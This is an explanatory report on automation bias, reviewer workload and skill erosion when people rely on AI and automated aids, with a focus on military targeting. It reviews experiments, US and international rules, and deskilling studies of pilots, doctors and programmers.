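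An interactive tutorial about the particular model led people who were already good at the task to rely on the model less in cases where they could outperform it. Tutorials did not change how much people with low ability relied on the model. This fits the earlier evidence that people need some skill at a task to tell good advice from bad. A general AI course for all ranks may therefore do little for an imagery analyst who can't read the images.

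Knowing that an answer is doubtful may also not stop people from using it. Washington Technology describes research at the Wharton business school in which people relied on a language model's judgement even when they knew it was wrong. The researchers call this "cognitive surrender". Among the West Point cadets, background knowledge of AI did not predict who followed wrong advice.

None of these studies shows that a literacy course reduces errors in a military unit months later, or helps people notice missing warnings. Heng's article on decisions to go to war treats education as only one of three supports, alongside institutions that keep audit trails and people whose job is to challenge assumptions. The article raises research questions about these measures but does not test them.

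In addition to a training course, CSET recommends that operators involved in lethal operations pass a qualifying exam for their role and that units renew their certification regularly. This is a sensible way to deal with software that changes after training, but it works only if the exam tests operators' decisions, because a written exam on the limits of neural networks would mostly measure what they can remember.

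Units also need someone who knows the product well. A former senior military official told Washington Technology that AI companies probably had only one or two people on site, if any, to help daily users. The same article found little evidence that the Pentagon was monitoring how AI tools affected their users.

### Competing tasks and time pressure

Even well-trained people may stop checking when they have other work to do. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), participants kept a simulated aircraft on course and managed its fuel by hand while automation monitored the engines. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, after about 20 minutes they became much worse at noticing its failures. When monitoring was their only task, they noticed failures very efficiently, whether or not the automation's reliability varied.

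The result is a reason to give people who review AI recommendations no other duties during a shift. An officer who approves targets while answering the radio and updating a map may miss errors that they would catch if reviewing were their only task.

Time pressure lowers accuracy, but it doesn't simply make people trust a machine more. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Rieger and Manzey (2022) gave people either 9 or 4.5 seconds to search X-ray images of luggage. In one experiment, the aid's advice came before the search, and the shorter time made people less accurate whether or not they had an aid. In the other, the advice came after the search, and the shorter time made only people without an aid less accurate.

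Showing the advice second may therefore help an analyst who has to work quickly. But in both experiments, people with an aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone, and time pressure did not make them follow it often enough to close that gap.

Another experiment suggests that a display that works well in a calm test may not be the best one when people are rushed. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2024), Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues gave people logic puzzles with several kinds of AI help. Time pressure changed which kinds were most useful. Armed forces would have to test displays at the pace at which they expect to work.

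### What a target quota leaves for review

If 20 reviewers share 1,000 recommendations in 24 hours and work without stopping, they have 20 × 24 × 60 = 28,800 minutes, or about 29 minutes per recommendation. With 12-hour shifts to allow for sleep, the time falls to about 14 minutes. If two people must also review each recommendation separately, it falls to about 7 minutes.

| Recommendations in 24 hours | Minutes each, no breaks | Minutes each, 12-hour shifts | Minutes each, 12-hour shifts and two reviewers |
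|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 28.8 | 14.4 | 7.2 |
| 10,000 | 2.9 | 1.4 | 0.7 |

Most cases may need only a brief look, which would let reviewers spend more than the average time on doubtful ones. If a brief look takes 5 minutes and a full investigation another 60, reviewers who work without breaks could look at all 1,000 recommendations and investigate about 400. With 10,000 recommendations, they could look briefly at only 5,760 and would have no time to investigate any.

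US forces struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran. Nobody has said publicly how many people reviewed them or how much vetting took place beforehand, so the table can't show how long reviewers spent on those targets. Review done before a war can be much slower than the strikes, but staff then have to check again that nothing has changed.

A quota for approved targets can pressure reviewers to approve unsound recommendations. Suppose 850 of 1,000 recommendations are sound and a commander demands 900 targets. Even perfect reviewers would have to approve at least 50 unsound ones or miss the quota. They would need about 1,060 recommendations to find 900 sound targets, which would leave less time to review each one.

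The pressure for targets tends to grow during a war. The former official who spoke to Washington Technology said that after about two weeks, forces run out of prepared targets and start demanding new ones. The new targets have had less time to go through slow peacetime checks, so reviewers may need longer on each one when commanders want them to work faster.

### When following the machine is the safer choice

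Hay points out that a commander who trusts their own judgement and turns out to be wrong may look reckless, while one who followed the AI can say they used the most advanced tool available. This gives officers a personal reason to follow advice they doubt.

Suppose an officer expects three times as much blame for wrongly overruling an AI as for wrongly following it. If q is the chance that the AI is wrong, the officer's expected blame is q for following it and 3 × (1 − q) for overruling it. Overruling is safer for the officer only if q is above 75 per cent. An officer who is 70 per cent sure that the AI is wrong would therefore protect their career by following it, even if both mistakes did equal harm to everyone else.

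Fear of blame can also make officers rely less on a machine, if they expect to be punished for trusting it. Hay's argument is plausible, but nobody has measured whether officers who approve targets are more afraid of being blamed for trusting the machine or for going against it.

Making people answer for their decisions can help if it rewards accuracy. In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that participants who were told they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer commission and omission errors. Commanders should therefore ask officers what they checked, including when they followed the AI and nothing went wrong. They should not treat an officer who can show good reasons for overruling the AI more harshly because it later proves right.

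CSET also recommends that each unit appoint a responsible AI officer to record system faults and user mistakes, as military safety officers already do for accidents. The records should also include AI advice that officers rejected. Users may hide their mistakes, though, if the records can end their careers.

### Why a second reviewer may add little

A second reviewer adds less protection against error when both reviewers look at the same screen, because they tend to miss the same things. Two reviewers who each catch 60 of 100 wrong recommendations would together catch 84 if their misses were independent, and fewer if their misses overlapped.

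Suppose the first reviewer misses 40 of 100 errors, and 30 of those 40 can't be detected from the screen. A second reviewer with the same screen can catch only the other 10. Catching 60 per cent of those raises the total caught from 60 to 66 but doubles the hours of review. If adding the second review halves the time for each check, the total could fall.

In the study by Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, pairs of students missed events and followed wrong advice as often as students working alone. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (2001) likewise found in *Aircrews and Automation Bias* that having a second crew member did not reduce such errors among professional pilots.

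Automation can also reduce the discussion that makes a second person useful. Hay describes NASA experiments in which crews used paper checklists or electronic ones with automated cues. When the cues were wrong, crews with electronic checklists followed them more often and talked less before deciding. In the original study, by Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992), 75 per cent of crews with the most automated checklist shut down the less damaged engine, compared with 25 per cent of crews with paper checklists. Few crews took part, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

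A second reviewer adds more when they have different evidence or a different question. For example, they could classify the original image before seeing the label or the first analyst's decision, or they could check the age of the target record against recent satellite pictures.

British targeting already divides some questions between people. *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (Summers, 2026) describes a legal adviser who considers whether forces could strike a target lawfully and a policy adviser who considers whether they should. A lawful strike might still split a coalition or lose the help of a local community. Separating these judgements is useful, but both advisers can be wrong if they rely on the same misidentified target.

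### What American rules require

The main American rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designers of such systems to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. It also requires a system to have shown suitable performance and reliability under realistic conditions. The directive calls for training in the system's limits and for displays that trained operators can readily understand.

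Testers can check some of this by measuring a weapon's error rate and asking operators to explain what a display shows. But the directive sets no measurable standard for an "appropriate" level of judgement, such as how many planted errors an operator has to reject. It also governs weapons rather than software that only advises. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains that the directive's categories depend mainly on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets. An operator who approves a target chosen by an AI may therefore count as having selected it.

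A revision of the directive could change this. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. CSIS argues for treating the whole chain of software and people that leads to a strike as a weapon system in its own right. This would bring targeting software such as Maven closer to the directive's testing requirements.

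The update might also weaken those requirements. Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to the defence secretary a week after the memorandum, concerned that a rapid revision could shorten testing or reduce operators' ability to exercise judgement. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* described the update as still pending. The 90 days ended on 3 September, but no revised directive seems to have become public by early December.

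The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate committee's draft defence bill would legally require the Pentagon to ensure "appropriate levels of human judgment". A law would be harder for the Pentagon to change than its own directive, but compliance would be no easier to test unless someone defined "appropriate".

### What international and allied rules require

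The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy (2023), which the United States launched and more than 50 states have endorsed, covers decision support as well as weapons. It says states should train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its capabilities and limits, so that they can make informed judgements and "mitigate the risk of automation bias". The declaration isn't legally binding, and a state could satisfy this provision with a course that has no effect on decisions.

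From 2024 to 2026, a United Nations group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) worked on a text under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. *Rolling text* (2025), the group's December draft, says states should take measures to "prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". It also calls for testing, training and understandable displays.

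The draft applies to weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention, so it would not cover an analyst who approves each of Maven's recommendations, even though automation bias is most obviously a risk in that job. For an autonomous weapon, the provision would matter mainly for the people who decide to launch it or who supervise it.

Negotiators weakened the text before adopting it by consensus on 4 September 2026. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) shows that the July draft still required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that the final version removed all four after Russia, the United States and other states insisted on changes. These deletions also matter for rules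 about human judgement, because operators can match their trust to a weapon's reliability only if someone can establish how reliable it is.

In a smaller change, the new wording required that a weapon "can be understood". During the final week, the chair explained that the change was made because it was difficult to ensure that people understood a weapon (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026, automatic transcript). A state could meet the new requirement by providing a clear manual, even if no operator had read it.

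The fate of the provision on automation bias is less certain. According to another United Nations transcript, one delegation praised it during the final session, so it was still in the draft then. Human Rights Watch does not list it among the deletions, which suggests but doesn't prove that it survived.

States also disagree about what the adopted wording requires. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye said that references to control and human judgement set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control. At a later meeting, Russia said that states should decide for themselves what form control takes, as recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

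In November, the convention's members agreed to develop new rules within two years but left open whether these would be legally binding. Farge (2026) reports in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* that about 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Decisions require consensus, so any one of the 128 members can block a precise standard. The mandate commits members to negotiate and changes nothing yet for operators.

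Britain's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, requires the relevant people to have an appropriate understanding of AI systems and their outputs. For weapons that identify, select and attack targets, it requires "context-appropriate human involvement". NATO's 2021 principles call for appropriate interaction between people and machines and testing within clearly defined uses. The Cove, which compares the policies of Australia's allies, offers five draft procedures for units because formal doctrine does not yet provide them.

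| Rule | Covers software that only advises? | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Generally no | "Appropriate" human judgement, training, clear displays and realistic tests of weapons |
| Political Declaration (2023) | Yes | Training that reduces the risk of automation bias |
| UN experts' draft (December 2025) | No | Measures against automation bias, training and understandable displays |
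| British policy (2022) | Yes | Appropriate understanding of systems and outputs |
| NATO principles (2021) | Yes | Appropriate human-machine interaction and testing within defined uses |

None of the five contains a testable standard of reliance. The American directive comes closest because it requires evidence of performance, but that evidence is mainly about the weapon.

### What a testable standard would look like

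A testable standard could require operators to reject at least 80 per cent of wrong recommendations and accept at least 90 per cent of right ones, while working at the pace they expect in war. It needs both figures because an operator could meet the first by rejecting everything. A third figure should cover targets or dangers that the system fails to flag. The right percentages would depend on how serious each kind of mistake is.

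The test also needs enough planted errors. An operator who catches only 60 per cent of wrong recommendations on average would still have about a 17 per cent chance of passing a test that requires catching at least eight out of ten. With 50 planted errors and a pass mark of 40, the chance falls below 1 per cent. At a realistic error rate of 2 per cent, 50 errors would require 2,500 recommendations, so it may be more practical to test a whole unit and spread the cases over several exercises.

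Airport security software can test screeners during ordinary work by inserting a picture of a weapon into the X-ray of a real bag, then displaying a message that it was a test. A targeting unit could insert false recommendations in a similar way, but only if technical barriers made it impossible for a false recommendation to reach a weapon. For live operations, re-examining a random sample of past decisions may be safer.

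### Is human review a safeguard or a formality?

Kahn (2025) argues in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* that putting a person in front of a machine creates a false sense of security. She gives the example of F/A-18 pilots. The US Navy tells them to keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because the flight computer handles the launch better. The pilots remain responsible but do not control the aircraft directly.

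The example shows that more human control isn't always safer, but it applies only partly to targeting. Engineers can test a catapult launch repeatedly under similar conditions, while a targeting system faces an enemy who tries to deceive it. A reviewer with other evidence is therefore more valuable in targeting.

Kahn and Summers both still see a role for human judgement. Kahn thinks armed forces may be better placed than companies to prevent automation bias, since they can control their users' training and procedures. Summers argues that Western militaries can't keep their present form of oversight if they use AI for targeting at machine speed, and should therefore redesign it. Before fully integrating these systems, he says, allied governments should decide which judgements must remain human.

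The experiments described earlier support part of each position. People caught many wrong recommendations when they could check the evidence, but often gave up correct answers when they had only their memory to rely on. No experiment has tested people who approve hundreds of real targets a day, so the claim that review becomes a formality at that speed is based on arithmetic and disputed accounts from war.

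The arithmetic is still enough to rule out some arrangements. If opening the evidence and comparing it with a recommendation takes at least five minutes, a unit that allows 90 seconds cannot be doing it for every target. A commander who wants review to remain a safeguard could set the number of recommendations by the time available to check them:

maximum recommendations = (reviewers × minutes each works) / minutes needed for each check

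If each check takes 30 minutes, twenty reviewers working 12 hours each can handle 480 recommendations a day. If more arrive, the commander can add reviewers or leave the rest for the next day. The UN experts' December draft would similarly limit the duration and area of an operation that uses autonomous weapons, and the number of engagements. None of the five rules in the table limits how many recommendations reach a human reviewer.

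Under a limit of this kind, a mobile missile launcher may leave or fire before anyone checks it. Commanders could have such targets checked first and make fixed buildings wait. Neither the limit nor this ordering helps a crew that has a minute to respond to an incoming missile. For that crew, most of the human judgement has to come earlier, when commanders decide where and when to allow automatic fire, and who must tell the crew if a sensor stops working.

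## Does relying on automation erode skill?

Skills fade when people stop using them, and skills that depend on memory and judgement generally fade faster than physical ones. There is much less direct evidence that AI has made trained professionals lose a skill. The results of the best-known study, of Polish doctors, have several other plausible explanations, and a later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. There is stronger evidence that people learning a skill learn less when AI does the work for them. AI can also help people learn, mainly when it gives hints, explanations or feedback and leaves them to do the task.

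### Bainbridge's argument

The classic argument comes from *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which is mostly about people who supervise industrial plants. It describes a designer who considers operators unreliable, automates as much as possible, and leaves them whatever was too hard to automate. The operators' job is then to watch the system and take over when it fails.

Operators who only watch an automated plant get no practice at controlling it. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while a beginner overshoots in both directions. Bainbridge argues that this physical skill deteriorates without use, especially the ability to judge the timing and size of each adjustment. A former expert who takes over after years of watching may therefore overshoot like a beginner. They may also be unable to tell whether strange readings come from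 a fault or from their own corrections.

Thinking skills also depend on practice. People recall knowledge more easily if they use it often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge doubts that classroom teaching can replace this experience. Operators also need an up-to-date picture of what the plant is doing, which takes time to form. At manually controlled plants, some operators came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build one. An operator who suddenly has to take over lacks that picture.

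Operators usually have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, so they need more skill than normal just when they are out of practice. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because operators rarely have to step in.

The first people to supervise an automated plant had learned to run it by hand, but Bainbridge warns that later generations will not have those skills. An organisation might therefore not notice a problem until its older staff retire.

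Bainbridge's paper is an argument and contains no measurements of how much skill operators lose or how quickly. The danger of lost skill also depends on whether anyone has to take over from the automation. Operators who are out of practice are less of a concern in a plant that can shut itself down safely and cheaply than in an aircraft, which cannot do so in flight.

### How fast unused skills fade

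*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined 189 results from 53 articles about people who learned a skill and then stopped using it. Performance barely changed immediately after training, but was 1.4 standard deviations lower after more than a year without use. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person would then do about as well as the eighth-lowest scorer among 100 newly trained people. Performance declined less on physical tasks than on cognitive ones, and less on tasks that depend on speed than on those that depend on accuracy.

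Physical skills still fade. MITRE's *The Doing* (2021), a review of this research, describes a 1948 experiment in which people were significantly worse at tasks combining perception and movement after 7 and 28 days. The figures for long gaps are less certain because most of the early studies covered short ones. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) makes this criticism of earlier reviews and draws on a much larger set of 1,344 results from 457 reports.

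Without practice, some of the skills a job requires can fade more than others. In a 1971 study, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained people to fly on instruments, then tested them after four months without flying. According to *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014), people who had learned to scan the instruments and handle the controls well could still do so. But they had become significantly worse at remembering the steps of a procedure, keeping track of which steps they had done, calculating in their heads, picturing the aircraft's position and recognising abnormal situations.

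People in these studies stopped doing the task altogether. Someone who supervises automation still sees the task and may sometimes do it by hand, so their skill could fade more slowly.

### Lost skill, missed learning or less effort

People who have learned a skill and kept it may still do badly without a tool, because they are used to help and are not trying as hard. A hypothetical example shows how researchers could tell this apart from losing the skill or never learning it.

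Suppose a hospital's doctors find 80 of 100 tumours on a set of test scans, and the hospital then installs an AI aid. A year later, with the aid switched off, they find 70 of 100 on a new set. To estimate how much of the drop the aid caused, researchers need a comparison group of doctors who worked all year without the aid and took the same two tests. If that group's score falls from 80 to 76, the second test was probably harder, and the aid accounts for about 6 of the 10 points lost.

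The 6-point drop could still reflect less effort. Researchers could test this by reminding the doctors that no aid will check their work, paying them for accuracy and recording how long they search. If the score returns to 76 straight away, the doctors still had the skill. If it stays at 70 despite their best efforts and recovers only after practice, they had lost some of it.

New doctors have no earlier score to compare against, so researchers would have to assign trainees at random to learn with or without the aid, then test everyone without it. They should test trainees both immediately and weeks later, because people can do well on the day of a lesson and soon forget it.

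### Airline pilots

Casner and colleagues tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours, in a NASA simulator with different parts of the automation switched off. Only two said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director, a display that shows which control movements to make, off. None practised navigating by radio beacons without the flight computer.

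The pilots' hand-flying was mostly sound. When they flew an arrival without either aid, they went off course on 1 of 48 assigned courses and missed 7 of 48 assigned speeds by more than 10 knots. On autopilot, they stayed on every course and missed 4 speeds. They had more trouble flying by hand in the busy minutes after abandoning a landing, when they missed 14 of 64 assigned speeds.

Navigation without the flight computer went much worse, and only one of the 16 pilots made no significant navigation errors. Fifteen could tune in a radio beacon, but seven misjudged the point for abandoning the landing by at least two nautical miles. Three descended below the permitted minimum altitude, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing.

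The pilots also struggled to diagnose faults. The researchers secretly disabled the warning system and made one altimeter give a wrong reading. All 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong, but five did not compare the reading with the other altimeters. Those five and seven others strayed from their assigned altitude. When a blocked sensor made every airspeed reading wrong, 15 pilots set off the stall warning, and half of all the pilots did so at least four times.

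All the pilots said they had trained thoroughly in radio navigation, so they had probably lost some of that skill rather than never learned it. But nobody had tested them before they began using automation, and the study had no comparison group. Some of these errors may be common among any pilots flying to an unfamiliar airport with a copilot told not to help. Pilots who practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings did no better on the faults than those who didn't. Casner and colleagues suggest that this practice may have covered only a few familiar failures.

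Attention may explain part of the result. When asked what they were thinking about, pilots gave answers unrelated to the flight about 20 per cent of the time with the flight computer and 5 per cent of the time without it. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors. The correlation was 0.56, but with only 16 pilots the true value could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. Pilots who stop following what the automation does may lose their navigation skills, but people who are easily distracted may also navigate worse for other reasons.

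### Doctors who look for growths in the bowel

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI detection in late 2021. The doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience. The centres then used the AI on some days and not on others.

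The researchers compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before the change and the three months after it. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of the 795 examinations before the change and 22.4 per cent of the 648 after it. The odds of finding one were still 31 per cent lower after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

Other changes at the centres could explain the fall. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas for reasons the researchers did not record, and busier doctors may have been tired or hurried. The study has no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel.

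Results from the days with AI support this explanation. Doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved without it before the change. Yet Budzyń and colleagues cite a review of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised detection by about 8 percentage points. Something such as a different mix of patients may therefore have lowered detection on all days. Alternatively, doctors who had begun to search less carefully could have missed more adenomas even with the AI on.

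Chance may have played a part too, because unusually high results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones even when nothing has changed. The five female doctors had an unusually high detection rate of 37.5 per cent before the change, while the 14 male doctors' rate was 25.2 per cent. Both rates fell to 22.4 per cent. The number of advanced adenomas found, which are more dangerous, stayed at about 0.06 per examination.

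Even if the AI did cause the fall, the doctors probably hadn't lost their skill through lack of practice, because they still did almost half of their examinations without AI. Budzyń and colleagues argue that such experienced doctors' skills were unlikely to change much in a few months. They use this point to dismiss the idea that skills drifted for other reasons, but it also counts against deskilling. They suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated, focused and responsible when they work without it. If so, the doctors were making less effort, which can still harm patients but may be quicker to correct than lost skill.

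*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) describes a Norwegian trial that tested what happened after AI was taken away. The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI, and counted those in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

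| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group performed significantly worse after the AI was removed. The inexperienced doctors' apparent gain of about 4 points disappeared once the researchers adjusted for which doctor did each examination. The three doctors with the lowest starting rates each did 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase, which raised the group's average. The AI had helped the inexperienced doctors find more polyps while it was on, but there is no sign that it taught them to find more without it.

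Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unaided work, so any effect may have been temporary. A temporary effect would fit reduced effort better than lost skill. But the Norwegian trial was not a strong test of deskilling. The AI did not improve the experienced doctors' results, so they may never have relied on it much. The margin of error in their results also allows for a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent. The inexperienced doctors' final phase came on average about 17 months after their first, and what they learned in that time could have hidden a loss of skill. The trial also has little evidence on the three who did few final examinations.

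### Programmers who learn with AI

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. The researchers randomly gave half of them an AI assistant that could write all the code. Everyone had up to 35 minutes and then took a quiz without AI.

Programmers who used AI scored 4.15 points lower on average on the 27-point quiz than those who worked without it, a gap of 0.74 standard deviations, and were not significantly faster. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. The programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them on their own, which probably taught them this skill. Checking AI-written code requires the same skill.

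Nobody knew Trio beforehand, so this was a failure to learn a skill rather than the loss of one. Programmers without AI scored higher on average at every level of experience. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, describes the participants as mostly junior, but over half had been coding for at least seven years.

The researchers watched screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group by how they had used the assistant.

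| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with a few questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
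| Repeatedly had it check or fix their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

People who tried to understand the code scored far higher than those who handed the work to the assistant, and most took only a few minutes longer than the fastest group. But the groups were very small, and participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked good questions may have been better learners anyway. The researchers also told everyone to work as fast as possible, which may have encouraged people to delegate. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it did not measure what participants remembered later.

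A natural experiment suggests that losing access to AI does not always leave programmers worse off. Kreitmeir and Raschky used Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023 to study 36,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers share code. According to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), less experienced programmers worked faster and wrote better code after they lost access, while experienced ones became slightly slower at routine tasks. ChatGPT was only a few months old at the time, so the study provides little evidence about the effect of relying on it for years.

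### When people stop trying

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. In the second, participants took a short test on fractions and then worked through 11 more problems, some with an AI assistant that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and set three final problems. Participants could skip any problem without penalty, so skipped problems offered one way to measure effort.

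People who had used the AI solved 71 per cent of the final problems, compared with 77 per cent for those who had worked alone. The AI group also skipped more problems, 10 per cent compared with 7 per cent, although that difference could be due to chance. The AI group solved about 79 per cent of the problems they attempted and the other group about 83 per cent, so skipping seems to explain only about a third of the gap. The gap was larger in the first experiment, at 57 per cent compared with 74 per cent, but the way the researchers excluded weak participants may have exaggerated it.

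Adults are unlikely to forget fractions in 15 minutes. People who got answers from the AI had less practice just before the final problems, and they may also have put less effort into those they attempted. Participants' pay did not depend on correct answers, so they had little reason to try hard. An experiment that paid for accuracy could show how much of the gap was due to effort.

Cheating could also distort the result. Liu and colleagues asked online participants not to use outside help but could not watch them. In two of Shen and Tamkin's early trials, also online, roughly a quarter to a third of the group assigned to work without AI used it anyway.

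Longer studies give better evidence that people learned less. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews several. In an experiment by Barcaui with 120 participants, those who studied with unrestricted use of a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later than those who studied without one. A drop in motivation after losing the chatbot is unlikely to last 45 days, so the chatbot users had probably learned less or forgotten more.

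### When AI improves skill

Some experiments in Fan's review found that AI made people better at working without it. In a trial by Kumar and colleagues, 968 people practised empathic communication while an AI evaluated and guided their attempts, and they improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures. Contractor and Reyes gave some of their 211 participants an AI assistant, and those people later scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a supervised test without it. Most of the gain remained a week later. The gain was concentrated among people who had asked the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had used it to generate text lost their gains once they had to work alone.

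The same AI model can help or harm learning depending on how designers set it up. Bastani and colleagues tested two versions of a GPT-4 tutor with about 1,000 school mathematics students. Students who used the ordinary version scored 48 per cent higher on practice problems than students without AI, but 17 per cent lower in a later exam that both groups took without AI. A version that gave hints instead of solutions raised practice scores by 127 per cent, with no detectable harm in the exam. The hints seem to have prevented the harm, but they did not clearly teach students more than practising without AI did.

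Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern. People who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65 per cent of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 per cent, about the same as people without AI. As with Shen and Tamkin's programmers, participants chose for themselves how to use the AI. Fan notes that researchers have randomly assigned what a tool offers but never how much of the thinking people do themselves, so the explanation that people learn by doing the thinking is plausible but unproven.

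Giving learners some direct help can work better than leaving more of the work to them. Fan describes a trial by Alsaiari and colleagues in which 329 students received different kinds of AI feedback. Students who got only reflective questions often did not act on them. Those who got specific directions had nearly three times the odds of revising their work, and a mix of directions and questions worked best. The trial measured revision rather than later skill, but the results suggest that beginners need some direct help before they can make use of reflective questions.

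The AI in the colonoscopy studies marked possible polyps during the examination, often before the doctor had found them. This is closer to giving answers than hints, which may be why the Norwegian trainees found more polyps with it but showed no lasting gain. An aid for trainees could instead show them what they had missed after they finished searching. Kumar and colleagues' results make this approach promising, but their participants were practising conversation, which is a different skill from finding a faint shape in an image.

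## Which military skills are at risk?

The US armed forces have had weaknesses in navigation, ship handling and targeting in the past thirty years, but AI did not cause them. The Navy stopped teaching navigation by the stars because satellites had replaced it, and it cut ship-handling training for new officers. Targeting skills declined during two decades of counterterrorism. Warnings that AI will erode intelligence analysis, staff planning and moral judgement are mostly predictions, backed by a few observations from exercises. An armed force can also lose a skill without any of its members forgetting it, if it stops training beginners, loses its instructors or leaves the work to a contractor.

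### Navigation and ship handling

In celestial navigation, a navigator finds a ship's position by using a sextant to measure the angles of the sun, moon and stars above the horizon. This skill became much less useful in the 1990s, when the US Air Force completed the GPS satellite network.

The Navy stopped teaching celestial navigation in stages. According to its own account on a Department of Defense news page, its officer training programme at civilian universities dropped the subject in 2000 and the Naval Academy did so in 2006. Military Times' *Naval Academy reinstates celestial navigation* (2015) gives 1998 for the Academy, perhaps because the Academy cut the subject back before removing it, and reports that the fleet ended all training in it in 2006. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Instill Fundamentals Seamanship and Navigation* reports that the Coast Guard Academy dropped the subject from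 2005 to 2008.

Training in celestial navigation returned for ships' navigators in 2011, and the Naval Academy resumed lessons in 2015. The Los Angeles Times (2015) attributes the Academy's decision to the growing threat of cyberattacks, which can disable computers but not a sextant. By then, about ten years' worth of Navy officers had missed the lessons. Ocean Navigator, a sailing magazine, found that the new teaching took up only three hours of a much broader course and left out the core work of a celestial navigator. Three hours is enough to introduce the method, but probably not to teach an officer to fix a position from a rolling deck.

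This is the clearest documented case of a technology displacing a military skill. Most of the officers affected never learned the skill rather than losing it. The Navy also gave it up on purpose, whereas nobody made a similar decision about ship handling. Giving it up probably did little harm as long as the satellites worked.

In 2017 the destroyers Fitzgerald and John S. McCain collided with merchant ships in separate accidents that killed 17 sailors. Early the next year, the Navy tested 164 randomly chosen junior officers in bridge simulators. All had qualified as officer of the deck, the person in charge of a ship's movements during a watch. Navy Times' *Troubling US Navy review finds widespread shortfalls in basic seamanship* (2018) reports that 27 passed with "no concerns", 108 with "some concerns" and 29 with "significant concerns". Many struggled to decide what to do when they had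 to act immediately to avoid a collision, according to Stars and Stripes' *Glaring deficiencies and decision paralysis*.

Examiners had concerns about 84 per cent of the officers, though "some concerns" covers a wide range. The Washington Times (2018) reports that ships' captains tried to put forward their most experienced officers, but the Navy refused because it wanted to test its most junior qualified ones. The result is still alarming, because the Navy already trusted these people to take charge of warships. But there was no earlier test to compare it with, so it doesn't show that officers had become worse, and officers on their first tour had little skill to lose.

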